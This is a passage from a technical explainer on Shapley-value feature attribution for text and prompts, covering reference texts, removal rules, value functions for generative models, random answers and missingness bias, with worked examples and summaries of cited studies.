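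An explainer can draw replacements independently of the kept words in two ways. It can take all the replacements for a coalition from one background text, which preserves the relations among them, or take each word from a different text, which destroys those relations too. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with two binary features that are both 1 in half of the data and both 0 in the other half. A model that multiplies them has an average output of 0.5 on the real pairs but 0.25 when the explainer draws each value separately. The attributions therefore add up to different totals under the two methods.

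### Compared with what?

Every attribution is relative to a reference, which sets the starting point v(no words), as the removal rule did in the earlier comparison. The reference can also determine which words get a nonzero attribution. If a word is identical to its counterpart in the reference, switching between them changes nothing in any coalition, so the word's attribution is exactly zero.

In the "not bad" example, the classifier gives the full review 0.80. Suppose it gives "not good" 0.10 and "very bad" 0.03. These outputs are again invented.

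| Reference | v(no words) | Attribution of "not" | Attribution of "bad" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "quite okay" | 0.60 | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| "not good" | 0.10 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "very bad" | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Average over "not good" and "very bad" | 0.065 | 0.385 | 0.35 | 0.735 |

The favourable verdict on "not bad" is entirely due to "bad" when the reference is "not good", and entirely due to "not" when the reference is "very bad". Both attributions are correct for their own comparison. The background sample in the last row gives the two words nearly equal scores, which describe neither comparison well.

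Sundararajan and Najmi regard this dependence as useful flexibility. Their example is a rejected loan applicant who wants to know about things that can still change. If the reference has the same age as the applicant, age gets zero and the explanation concentrates on features such as education. The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that somebody has to pick the reference and the reader has to keep it in mind. Zeros need particular care to interpret. In a tabular example from Chen and colleagues, the reference is the average person, so someone of average height and weight gets zero for both. In text, "the" or "is" may score zero just because the reference has the same word in the same place.

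Researchers disagree about what makes a good starting point. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) prefers the average output, on the ground that a single reference input can be arbitrary. Its example is a model that predicts salaries, where a comparison with the average is easy to understand. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), which studies simple neural networks rather than text models, argues that the baseline should set a meaningful reference level for the output, especially where decisions depend on a specific value. For a sentiment classifier with a cut-off at 0.5, a reference text that scores 0.5 would make the sign of the sum of the Shapley values match the label. An average over a background of mostly favourable reviews might instead start at 0.8, and a review that scores 0.7 would then have a negative sum even though the classifier labels it positive.

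### Why background samples fit text poorly

Every row in a table has the same columns, so the explainer can replace one person's age with another's and the result is still an age. Texts have no such columns. If the review being explained has five words and a background review has two hundred, the data don't determine which of the two hundred should replace the third word. The explainer can cut the longer text or pad the shorter one, but position 3 still doesn't mean the same thing in both.

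Using background texts of equal length does not help much. If "the acting never convinces anyone" is the background for "plot is fun but confusing", keeping only "fun" and "confusing" produces "the acting fun convinces confusing". The grammar is broken, and the replacements bring in their own sentiment, since "convinces" can affect the classifier. Averaging over many background texts is supposed to cancel such effects, but the classifier's average reaction to garbled sentences may differ from its reaction to missing information. A background of 100 texts also multiplies the number of model runs by 100. The choice of background also gives a dishonest developer another way to influence the scores.

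Text explainers therefore mostly use a single reference. The all-mask text is the easiest to construct because it automatically has the right length. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026), which compares attribution methods for a type of classifier that combines predictions from random subsets of the input, computes Baseline Shapley with mask tokens in one set of experiments. It uses a space token in its experiments on jailbreaking, where an attacker writes prompts to get around a chat model's safeguards, so the zero point differs between the two tasks. An all-padding text also has the right length, but if the software blocks attention to padding, the classifier in effect receives an empty text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) explicitly starts from the classifier's output on an empty text, because its version of KernelSHAP passes only the kept words to the classifier.

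Writing a neutral sentence by hand takes more work, and it requires a way to tell whether the sentence is neutral. Lu proposes testing whether the model gives a class the same probability after seeing the replacement as it would with no information. Lu concedes that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for a replacement to be uninformative in combination with other words. For example, "not" may carry little sentiment alone but still reverse the word after it. Lu's method avoids estimating the class probabilities without information by reweighting the sampled replacements according to the model's uncertainty.

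A contrasting sentence differs from the original only in the words under study, as "very bad" differs from "not bad", and is not meant to be neutral. The attributions explain the difference between the model's outputs for the two sentences. This helps explain, for example, why a classifier treats two nearly identical complaints differently. Because shared words always score zero, the method cannot show which of all the words in a complaint matter.

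### The case for Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi set out to explain why so many methods claim to be the only fair one. They list seven earlier approaches to explaining individual predictions, all based on the Shapley value or an extension of it. These approaches give different results because they treat absent features differently.

The Shapley axioms apply to the value function, so they can fail for the model itself. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that computes y² and ignores a second feature, x. In their data, one very rare row has x = 5 and y = 5, while all other rows have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2 with equal frequency. The output for the rare row is 25, and the average output is about 2.5. Under the conditional value function, learning x = 5 reveals that y must be 5, so x gets half of the difference, 11.25, although the model never uses it. Baseline Shapley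 gives x a score of zero for any reference. Conditional scores could therefore wrongly suggest to a regulator that a model uses a forbidden feature.

The same thing happened on real data when Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features. Conditional scores based on the raw training data were non-zero for the other seven, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. The conditional scores were also unstable. If every value in a record is unique in the data, any one feature identifies the whole record, so all features get equal credit whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this.

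Their positive result is that Baseline Shapley is the only method that meets a list of requirements on the model itself, apart from some technical conditions. Features that the model ignores must get zero attribution. Attributions for a sum of two models must be the sums of the attributions for each model. Interchangeable features with equal values must get equal attributions. If the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising the feature must not lower its attribution. Finally, changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change the attributions.

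It is less clear how much of this applies to text, because the proof assumes numerical features and a function with bounded derivatives, whereas words have no units and mostly cannot be ranked. The first two requirements follow directly from the formula and hold for text as well, but the claim that no other method could meet the whole list does not automatically transfer. Sundararajan and Najmi also correct Lundberg and Lee, who had argued that local accuracy, missingness and consistency suffice for uniqueness. A method that always adds the features in one fixed order meets all three, yet for a product of three features it favours whichever is added last, so equal treatment of interchangeable features has to be an explicit requirement.

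None of these requirements concerns whether the altered inputs make sense. Sundararajan and Najmi note that Baseline Shapley is likely to build unrealistic inputs, such as photographs with some pixels turned black. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) consider this a serious defect in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*. They point out that if an image classifier tends to label pictures with many black pixels "dog", the explanation for a picture of a dog will partly reflect that tendency. Their alternative, Joint Baseline Shapley, takes the density of the data into account but gives up some of Sundararajan and Najmi's requirements to do so. The objection applies to a string of mask tokens at least as much as to black pixels. A carefully worded reference sentence reduces the problem if the mixtures of original and reference also read naturally.

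### Learning the reference from the model

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, reject the idea that a baseline has to look natural. What matters, in their view, is whether it switches off the patterns that the network uses without setting off new ones. A pattern here is a group of features that has an effect only when all of them are present. Its strength is

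$$U_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

and the Shapley value divides each pattern's strength equally among its members. For "not bad" with deletion, the invented outputs from earlier give −0.20 for "not" alone, −0.45 for "bad" alone and 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.95 for the pair. Half of 0.95 added to each single-word effect gives 0.275 and 0.025, the attributions found before.

A wrong baseline breaks one pattern into several. Ren and colleagues use the function w·(p − 2)·(q − 3) at p = 3 and q = 4, where the output is w. Setting p to 2 or q to 3 makes the product zero, so these are the right baselines. With them, the only pattern is the interaction between p and q, and each feature gets an attribution of w/2. With 1 as the baseline for both, the output when both features are missing is 2w, and the effects become −4w for p, −3w for q and 6w for the pair. The attributions are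 then −w for p and 0 for q, so p seems harmful and q irrelevant, although the function and the input have not changed.

Ren and colleagues therefore define the best baseline as the one that leaves the fewest strong patterns. Counting all patterns takes too much computation, so they adjust the baseline values by gradient descent to shrink the effects that appear when few features are present, where spurious patterns tend to occur. They tested the idea on formulas, tables and images, and reported no experiments on text in the main paper.

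The experiment used 20 images from each of two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). It divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid, masked random cells and measured how much pattern strength remained or newly appeared relative to the original. Lower values are better.

| Replacement for hidden image cells | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
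| Mean value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional replacement | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The mean value comes second on MNIST and last on CIFAR-10, which suggests that no fixed convention works everywhere. The learned baseline's lead is less surprising, since it is trained to do much the same thing that the measure tests. On 100 artificial functions with known answers, the method found the right baseline for about 98% of the variables. On another set of artificial functions, it produced correct Shapley values for every variable, while the alternatives managed between 34% and 83%. The Shapley values counted as correct were derived from the same principle of fewest patterns, so the test shows that the method finds the solution it was designed to find. Ren and colleagues assume that the simplest set of patterns is also the truest account of a network,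 and they support this assumption by appeal to Occam's razor.

This method would need some adaptation for text. Gradient descent adjusts numbers, so it could learn a vector for each absent position but not a word directly, and the vector might not correspond to anything in the vocabulary. Ren and colleagues would accept such a vector in principle. They do list the amount of computation the method needs as its drawback, and learning a new reference for every text length would add to it.

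### Baseline Shapley on financial text

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, instead write their references by hand. To test whether Baseline Shapley agrees with what a financial analyst would expect, they state those expectations as axioms. If a word raises the output in every context compared with its reference, its attribution must not be negative. Replacing it with one that gives at least as high an output in every context must not lower the attribution. Further axioms cover diminishing and increasing effects, the comparison of two words in one text, and the comparison of the same word in two models. Baseline Shapley satisfies them all. The proofs are short because each attribution is a weighted average of differences in output, and an average of non-negative numbers cannot be negative.

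One proposed axiom fails because the scores of two different words in two different models are not comparable in general. This is true even if one word has the larger effect whenever the other is absent, because the scores also depend on how each model combines the two words.

The first examples use FinBERT, a BERT model for financial text, with a sentiment score from −1 to 1. A statement that a company reported strong earnings for the quarter scores 0.94. The reference, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scores −0.04. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for the time phrase. When "stable" replaces "strong", "stable" gets 0.57 and "earnings" rises to 0.34. The word "earnings" and its reference are unchanged, so its higher Shapley value comes entirely from its interaction with "stable".

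One example shows every output of a sector classifier, BART-Large-MNLI, which can sort texts into categories without being specifically trained on them. The text describes the lending company Upstart as a leading AI lending marketplace, and the reference is the same text without "AI" and "lending".

| Words kept | Probability of "technology" | Probability of "finance" |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 | 0.16 |
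| "AI" | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| "lending" | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| both | 0.56 | 0.33 |

For "technology", "AI" gets ½·[(0.82 − 0.24) + (0.56 − 0.05)] ≈ 0.55 and "lending" gets about −0.22. For "finance", "AI" gets −0.31 and "lending" gets 0.48. Deletion works unusually well here because both words are optional modifiers, so all four texts the classifier processes are ordinary English sentences rather than fragments. Few words in a typical sentence can be removed this way, and Chen and Guo score only the words they selected.

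Hand-written references can still mislead. In a comparison of "stable earnings" at Amazon and at Coca-Cola, the two scores add up to 0.74 for Amazon and 1.13 for Coca-Cola, while the full statements score 0.61 and 0.91, so the reference sentences score about −0.13 and −0.22. The reference scores differ because each reference keeps the company's name, and this accounts for 0.09 of the 0.39 difference between the totals.

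The largest experiment concerns the risk sections of annual reports and treats each heading as a player. A typical report has about five headings, so there are 32 coalitions to evaluate. Chen and Guo use an empty text as the reference to explain the absolute level of risk, and the previous year's report to explain the change. For the shoe company Crocs, the 2021 report compared with the 2020 report scores 5.33 on a scale from −10 to 10. Financial and accounting risks contribute 2.80 and company strategy 1.84, which is consistent with the company's debt-financed purchase of another brand. Risks from the economy contribute −0.70, as the pandemic eased.

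The results for the empty reference are much weaker evidence because of how Chen and Guo obtained the outputs. They gave ChatGPT 5.2 the full risk section and asked it, in the same prompt, to score every combination of headings, so the "absent" headings were always in the model's input. They also told it to give the empty combination a score of 0, so v(no words) was assigned rather than measured. For Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report, credit risks received 4.04 of 10 points and general risk factors only 0.22. Chen and Guo credit the model with recognising that the general risks were boilerplate, but their prompt had instructed it to score boilerplate at 0. These attributions show how ChatGPT divides up a score when asked to, not how its score would change if a section were missing. The Crocs experiment comes closer to testing that because it sends a separate comparison for each coalition,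 which took about two minutes per explanation instead of ten seconds.

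## Missing words in prompts to generative models

A generative language model, such as the one behind a chat assistant, continues a text, called a prompt, one token at a time. Scoring the words of a prompt still requires a removal rule and a value function, but those used for classifiers cannot be applied directly, because most generative models have no mask token and output a sequence of words rather than a probability for each of a few categories.

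The removal rule can also distort the result in more ways when the output is open-ended. A sentiment classifier returns a probability of "positive" for any text, however odd, whereas a generative model can generate text about the gap. If the explainer removes the source text from a translation prompt, the model may generate a request for it. If the explainer deletes "not" from "Do not mention the price", the remaining prompt is a complete instruction with the opposite meaning. The answer may change a lot in both cases, but only because the removal changed the request.

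### Removal in a decoder-only model

Most generative models are "decoder-only", which means that what they compute at each position depends only on that position and the ones before it. Removing a word therefore doesn't affect the computations at earlier positions, but it may change all the later ones. The model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position.

Deleting a word moves every later token to an earlier position. GPT-2 (2019) has a learned vector for each position number, so these tokens all receive different position vectors. Many newer models, including Mistral 7B, encode the distance between tokens instead. In these models, deletion only shortens the distances between tokens before the deleted word and tokens after it.

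Blocking attention to a word leaves all positions unchanged, as it does in BERT, but it cannot fully hide the last word of a prompt. The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, and each layer adds the information gathered through attention to the vector already there. The last word therefore still affects the prediction, even if no position can attend to it. This matters when an explainer scores the words of an unfinished sentence by their effect on the next word. Chat software usually adds fixed markers after the user's text, which avoids this problem because the model then predicts from a marker instead of a word being scored.

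If the model has no mask token, the explainer has to replace a missing word with something else, such as a padding token, a space, an underscore or the "..." that SHAP's text tool uses. Some of these strings already have meanings in ordinary text. A row of underscores often marks a fill-in-the-blank exercise, and three dots can mark an omission from a quotation or a speaker trailing off.

### Turning an answer into a number

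The Shapley formula needs a single number for each altered prompt. One option is to fix the answer y that the model gave to the full prompt and measure how probable this answer remains:

$$v(S)=\log p(y\mid x_S)=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t\mid x_S,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

x_S is the altered prompt, and y₁ to y_m are the tokens of the answer. The explainer supplies the answer and records the probability the model assigns to each token, so the model generates no new text. The logarithm is useful because the probability of a long answer is tiny. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.005. However, the measure depends on exact wording. If the model would answer the altered prompt with "It is Paris" instead of "Paris", v(S) falls although the content is the same. Using this measure also requires token probabilities, which many commercial services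 do not fully disclose.

When a model answers with one letter, the explainer can compare two tokens directly. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024), a working paper since revised with newer models, audits market research that uses language models in place of consumers. In one prompt, the model must choose between two flights, A for $200 with a travel time of 5 hours and B for $350 with a travel time of 2 hours, and answer with a single letter. The value function is the log-odds of "A" against "B".

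The answer to the full prompt may not be the only one of interest. Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues (2023), in *TextGenSHAP*, explain answers to questions about long documents, where removing a passage can produce an answer that nobody listed in advance. They treat each piece of the prompt as a voter and each possible answer as a candidate. The credit of piece i for answer y is an average over coalitions:

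$$\phi_i(y)=E_S\bigl[\max\bigl(0,\;p(y\mid x_{S\cup\{i\}})-p(y\mid x_S)\bigr)\bigr]$$

A piece of the prompt gets credit when adding it makes an answer more probable, and decreases in probability count as zero. The explainer therefore needs to track only the answers that the model produces. But because the formula ignores decreases, the credits for one answer can add up to more than the difference in its probability between the full and the empty prompt.

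In another approach, the model writes a new answer to each altered prompt, and the answer is scored by its similarity to the original. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, gave GPT-4.1 mini a list of symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. A separate model turned each answer into a vector, and v(S) was the cosine of the angle between the vectors for the new and original answers. According to Naudot and colleagues, TokenSHAP, an earlier method that scores the individual tokens of a prompt, uses the same measure. The measure requires no access to probabilities and tolerates paraphrase, but it depends on how the second model represents the answers. Two answers that name different diseases in otherwise identical sentences may score as similar. A request for more information may score as very different from the original answer, which would make the word whose removal triggered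 it appear important.

If the model is acting as a classifier, the explainer can compare whole distributions over the classes. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TabSHAP*, study a language model fine-tuned on table rows written out as text, for example "age:50 workclass:private". Several tokens can express the same class, such as "Yes" and "yes". The method therefore takes the ten most probable next tokens, adds up the probabilities of those that belong to each class and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The value function is

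$$v(S)=1-\frac{\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{full}},P_S)}{\ln 2}$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the average divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. It is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2 for distributions with no overlap, so v(S) lies between 0 and 1.

This measure covers changes in all classes but loses their direction. Suppose the full row gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80. Then v(S) is about 0.97 if the altered row lowers that probability to 0.60, and about 0.96 if it raises it to 0.95. A field that supports the verdict and one that opposes it can therefore receive similar scores. Chaudhary and colleagues then shift all scores so that the lowest is zero and rescale them to sum to 1, which removes any remaining negative signs.

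### What current methods put in the gap

TextGenSHAP replaces missing tokens with padding tokens, whose effect depends on whether the software blocks attention to them. The method first scores whole documents, then sentences in the documents that contribute most, and finally words in the highest-scoring sentences. This order is mainly meant to save computation on prompts of up to 20,000 tokens, but it also means that the document-level scores come from prompts in which every remaining document is intact.

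*EnsembleSHAP* replaces missing words with a mask token for BERT and with a space for Vicuna-7B, a chat model that has no mask token. It also fine-tunes BERT for ten epochs on texts with masked words but gives Vicuna-7B no extra training. Attribution scores from the two settings therefore reflect differences in both the replacement and the model's training on texts with missing words.

TabSHAP omits absent text, but only in whole "key:value" units. If the tokenizer splits "50" into "5" and "0", omitting only the "5" from "Age: 50" would leave "Age: 0", a false statement about the person rather than a missing one. Omitting the whole unit leaves a shorter list of true statements and keeps the instruction around the list the same. The shorter list is still readable, though it is unusual for the fine-tuned model, which has seen only complete rows.

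Removing larger units makes a prompt less strange because it creates fewer breaks between kept and removed text. If an explainer keeps each unit with a probability of one half, any two neighbouring units have a 50% chance of being treated differently. A prompt of 50 words then has about 24 breaks on average, while the same prompt has 4.5 if divided into ten phrases and two if divided into five paragraphs. Larger units can work well, as in the symptom lists of Naudot and colleagues, where the question remains grammatical whichever symptoms are kept. With every symptom removed, however, the question asks for a diagnosis but gives no information about the patient.

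Larger units also change what the scores mean. Mohammadi measured the share of total credit, ignoring signs, that went to the prices and travel times in sixteen versions of the flight question. For the model Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share was 19.1% with 49 separate pieces, 40.8% with ten phrases, and 64.7% when the four values were separate and everything else formed a single unit. The share rises partly because the credit for "costs $200" also includes the credit for "costs", and partly because positive and negative effects cancel inside a large unit. A higher share therefore isn't evidence that larger units describe the model more accurately.

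Another way to limit fragments is to use grammar. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) arranges a sentence as a tree, with each word below the word it modifies. A word can join a coalition that includes words from one level of the tree only if the coalition also includes all words on higher levels. The word being scored can still join before the words above it, even if the coalition is empty, so an adjective can appear without its noun. The level rule excludes many other odd combinations, but the scores no longer add up to the total change in output.

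### Does the replacement matter?

Amara and colleagues compared two ways of removing words when testing explanations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They either blocked attention to the words or replaced them with random tokens from the vocabulary. The task was to predict the next word of sentences with 5 to 15 tokens. For each explanation, they kept the highest-scoring words, removed the others and recorded how far the probability of the original prediction fell. An explanation counts as faithful if the fall is small.

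On Mistral 7B, the two rules gave nearly the same results. On GPT-2, explanations appeared slightly less faithful with random tokens, which Amara and colleagues attribute to random tokens altering the context of the remaining words. The ranking of the explanation methods stayed the same on both models. However, the rule varied only in the test. The scores being tested all came from blocked attention, so the comparison doesn't show whether random tokens would have produced different scores. It also leaves out deletion.

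Mohammadi varied the replacement for missing words while computing the scores themselves. The standard set-up replaces each missing word with an underscore. The alternatives were an empty string and five sets of random tokens. In a separate test, Mohammadi kept the underscore and changed only the scale of the output. The sixteen flight questions have 784 word scores in total.

| Change from underscores and log-odds | Median share of prices and travel times | Scores with the same sign as before | Median rank correlation with the original scores |
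|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.1% | – | – |
| Empty string | 24.6% | 556 of 784 | 0.67 |
| Random tokens (range over five sets) | 19.4% to 23.3% | 554 to 586 of 784 | 0.58 to 0.65 |
| Probability of "A" | 16.4% | 695 of 784 | 0.94 |
| Log-probability of "A" | 24.2% | 684 of 784 | 0.94 |

The share of the prices and travel times stays below a quarter throughout, and Mohammadi concludes that this summary does not depend on the replacement. The scores of individual words are much less stable. With an empty string instead of an underscore, 29% of them change sign, compared with 11% to 13% when only the scale changes. Some of these reversals probably involve scores close to zero, and sampling error adds a few more. Still, a user who wants to know whether a word pushed the answer towards "A" should not rely on a single replacement. The results come from one model and one type of question.

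### When the same prompt gives different answers

Chat models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. If v(S) depends on the answer's text, it is also random. Naudot and colleagues show that this can violate efficiency, the property that attributions add up to the difference between the values of the full and empty prompts.

Efficiency holds because the terms for intermediate coalitions cancel. In a two-word prompt, v(first word) is added in the first word's attribution and subtracted in the second word's. If the software queries the model separately for each attribution, the two values of v(first word) may differ. Suppose, using invented similarity scores, that v(none) = 0.20, v(second word) = 0.50 and v(both) = 1, but v(first word) is 0.70 on one query and 0.60 on the next.

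φ(first) = ½·[(0.70 − 0.20) + (1 − 0.50)] = 0.50

φ(second) = ½·[(0.50 − 0.20) + (1 − 0.60)] = 0.35

The attributions add up to 0.85 instead of 0.80. The extra 0.05 is half the difference between the two queries. Caching, which means storing the first result for each coalition and reusing it, restores the correct sum. It also reduces the number of model runs for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. But the attributions then depend on which answer came first. With 0.70 in the cache they are 0.50 and 0.30, and with 0.60 they are 0.45 and 0.35. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look less random than it is in use.

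Averaging several answers per coalition makes the scores more stable but does not restore efficiency if the software draws new answers each time it evaluates the same coalition, because two averages of random answers rarely match exactly. An explainer can avoid this mismatch by caching each coalition's average.

Shapley values should also give a score of zero to a word without influence, but caching does not fully guarantee this. Naudot and colleagues prove the property only when the measured outputs are identical with and without the word in every coalition. A word that has no effect on the model's probabilities may still fail this condition, because the prompts with and without it are cached separately and their answers are separate random draws. Mohammadi avoids the problem by reading the probabilities of "A" and "B" directly from the model instead of sampling an answer.

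### Removing a price or changing it

Mohammadi uses the Shapley value to study two different interventions, replacing words with underscores and rewording a prompt. In the "word game", the players are the 49 words, values and line breaks of the flight question. In the "edit game", the players are changes to a complete prompt, such as "is priced at" for "costs" or a semicolon for a comma. Ten such edits leave the offer unchanged, and an eleventh player raises or lowers the price of Flight A by $150. Every altered prompt in the edit game is a complete question that a researcher could have written.

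The results can differ widely, as they do for the price of Flight A. Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta, chooses A with a probability of 0.438 on the original prompt. In the word game, "$200" has a Shapley value of only 0.19 log-odds. Replacing "$200" alone with an underscore lowers the log-odds by 1.88, to a probability of about 0.11. Changing "$200" to "$350" lowers them by 3.25, to a probability of about 0.03. The last two figures are of practical use because they show how the model chooses when A has no stated price and when A costs more. The Shapley value averages the effect of "$200" over thousands of prompts with other gaps, many of which leave little context for the price.

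Such averages can even reverse the sign of a word's effect. The "$350" of Flight B has a Shapley value of −0.03, slightly towards B, but in the full prompt it moves the log-odds 1.50 towards A, as a high price for B should. The score largest in magnitude, −1.30, belongs to the "B." at the end of the instruction to answer "A or B." When "B." is the only word visible among the underscores, it shifts the log-odds by −4.94. Such a prompt gives the model little other information, so part of the large score probably comes from prompts that no researcher would use.

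The two games also rank the parts of the wording differently. For each of the ten edits, Mohammadi compared the size of its effect with the total score of the words it touches. The median rank correlation was between 0.07 and 0.27 for the four models tested, so a low word score does not guarantee that rewording has little effect. A low score for the prices also does not mean that prices have no effect on the models' choices. When one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other, every model chose it with a probability above 0.9.

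The edit game avoids prompts with missing words, but someone has to write the alternatives, and its scores apply only to those alternatives. Its results also depend on the surrounding wording. After all ten edits, the same $150 increase in the price of Flight A lowers Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 2.50 instead of 3.25.

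## Why texts with missing words fall outside the training distribution

Mohammadi's reworded prompts were all complete questions, but a Shapley explanation that uses a removal rule puts most of its weight on texts missing a large part of the original. The Shapley formula determines how large that part is, whatever the model or removal rule.

### How much of the text is missing

*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) describes sampling random orders of entry as the most direct way to estimate a Shapley value. In a random order of a twenty-word sentence, word i is equally likely to be in any position, so the number of other words present when it enters is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 19. Half the weight in the Shapley value therefore falls on comparisons with fewer than ten other words present.

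BERT's pretraining hid about 12% of tokens, or two to three words in twenty. But in a Shapley value for a twenty-word text, 85% of the weight falls on comparisons where at least one text is missing four or more words.

KernelSHAP computes the same values by regression and runs the model on very short texts even more often. According to *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025), it picks a coalition size s, the number of words kept out of M, with probability proportional to 1/(s(M − s)). For M = 20, this is about 0.053 for one word and 0.01 for ten, so KernelSHAP samples one-word texts as a group about five times as often as ten-word texts.

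| Words kept out of 20 | Possible texts | Share of KernelSHAP's draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 14.8% |
| 2 | 190 | 7.8% |
| 5 | 15,504 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 184,756 | 2.8% |
| 19 | 20 | 14.8% |

Nearly a quarter of the draws keep at most two words. According to *RelShap*, KernelSHAP evaluates all coalitions of a given size when the budget permits. The default budget of 2,088 runs is enough to cover the 210 texts with one or two words, so the classifier's output on each word alone can affect the explanation.

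The uneven draws are consistent with the equal weights of the Shapley formula. To score word i, the regression in effect multiplies the output of a text with s words by 1 − s/M if the text contains word i and by −s/M if it does not. A fraction s/M of the texts with s words contain word i. The total influence of these texts is therefore proportional to 1/(s(M − s)) · s(M − s), which is the same for every s.

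SHAP's default Partition explainer also depends on texts with many words missing. It groups the words in a tree, and half the weight for any word goes to comparisons in which all the words on the other side of the tree's first split are missing.

### Confident answers to fragments

A classifier that wasn't trained on texts with missing words may give arbitrary outputs for them, so that retraining it on the same data would produce different ones. It may also favour one class regardless of which words remain, or assign a very high probability to a label that the remaining words don't support.

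*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace et al., 2018) documented this unwarranted confidence in models that predate BERT. Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the words that seemed least important to the model, as long as its prediction stayed the same. Their test sets included SQuAD, which contains questions about a paragraph of text, and SNLI, which contains pairs of sentences. For each SNLI pair, the model decides whether the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. On average, 2.27 words of a SQuAD question and 1.50 words of an SNLI hypothesis were enough to preserve the prediction. One SQuAD question, about what Tesla spent Astor's money on, shrank to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

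Unlike the models, people did much worse when the texts were shortened. When Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers the shortened SQuAD questions, the workers' score fell from 80.6 to 31.7. For SNLI pairs in which the hypothesis follows from the premise, it fell from 76.4 to 27.7. The shortened texts also looked haphazard to the workers, who showed little or no consistent preference for them over texts of the same length with randomly chosen words.

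The search selected fragments that preserved the prediction, so its results don't show how confident a model is on a typical fragment. This selection matters less for very short texts, because a KernelSHAP run that covers all single-word texts will include any single word the search would have found.

BERT classifiers behave similarly. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) searched for the tokens that best preserve a classifier's confidence when only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens are kept. On SNLI, their best search method found selections that made BERT 1.65 percentage points more confident, on average, than the complete text did.

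*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) raises the same concern about decoder-only models but does not measure how unusual the altered prompts are. It builds on "soft" tests of attributions, which remove each word with a probability that depends on its score. These tests were meant to keep altered inputs closer to ordinary ones than a fixed cut-off does, but they still set a removed word's entire vector to zero. Only the choice of words is random, so each altered prompt is as unfamiliar to the model as any other prompt with zero vectors in it.

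### Missingness bias

When a model's predictions shift systematically because of the removal rule itself, the shift is known as missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by counting predicted labels. Let p_c be the share of unaltered inputs to which the model assigns class c, and q_c the share of altered inputs to which it assigns that class. Then

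$$\text{missingness bias}=\sum_{c} q_c\,\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

This sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the class frequencies for altered texts from those for complete texts. It is zero if the frequencies are the same. If a classifier labels half of all complete reviews positive but 80% of the altered ones, the bias is 0.8·ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19.

The formula compares totals, so it misses errors that cancel. If every positive review were classified as negative and just as many negative ones as positive, the result would be zero. The bias can also be large when the classifier is working correctly. Suppose 52% of reviews are positive and a perfect classifier receives only empty texts. Its best guess is always "positive", so the bias is ln(1/0.52), or about 0.65. Averaging the predicted probabilities would avoid this problem, because the classifier would return the true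 share, 0.52, for each empty text. A high value is therefore most informative when the altered inputs still contain enough evidence for the correct label.

#### Where the term comes from

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "missingness bias" for image classifiers in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out small squares in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with many categories, and classified the images with ResNet-50, a convolutional network. As they blacked out more squares, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated categories such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because the network was responding to the pattern of black squares. The predictions changed quickly even when the least important squares were removed first. With a quarter of the image gone, the predictions had little to do with its content.

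Jain and colleagues measured the shift by its effect on class entropy, −Σ q_c ln q_c, which falls as predictions concentrate on fewer classes. If the model predicts K classes equally often on clean images, the KL formula equals ln K minus this entropy, so the KL value rises by as much as the entropy falls.

The bias also affected explanations of these image classifiers. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours. The sets of squares rated most important under different colours agreed almost as little as random sets would. The problem largely disappeared when they used a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, and dropped the tokens of the missing patches while leaving the position codes of the others unchanged.

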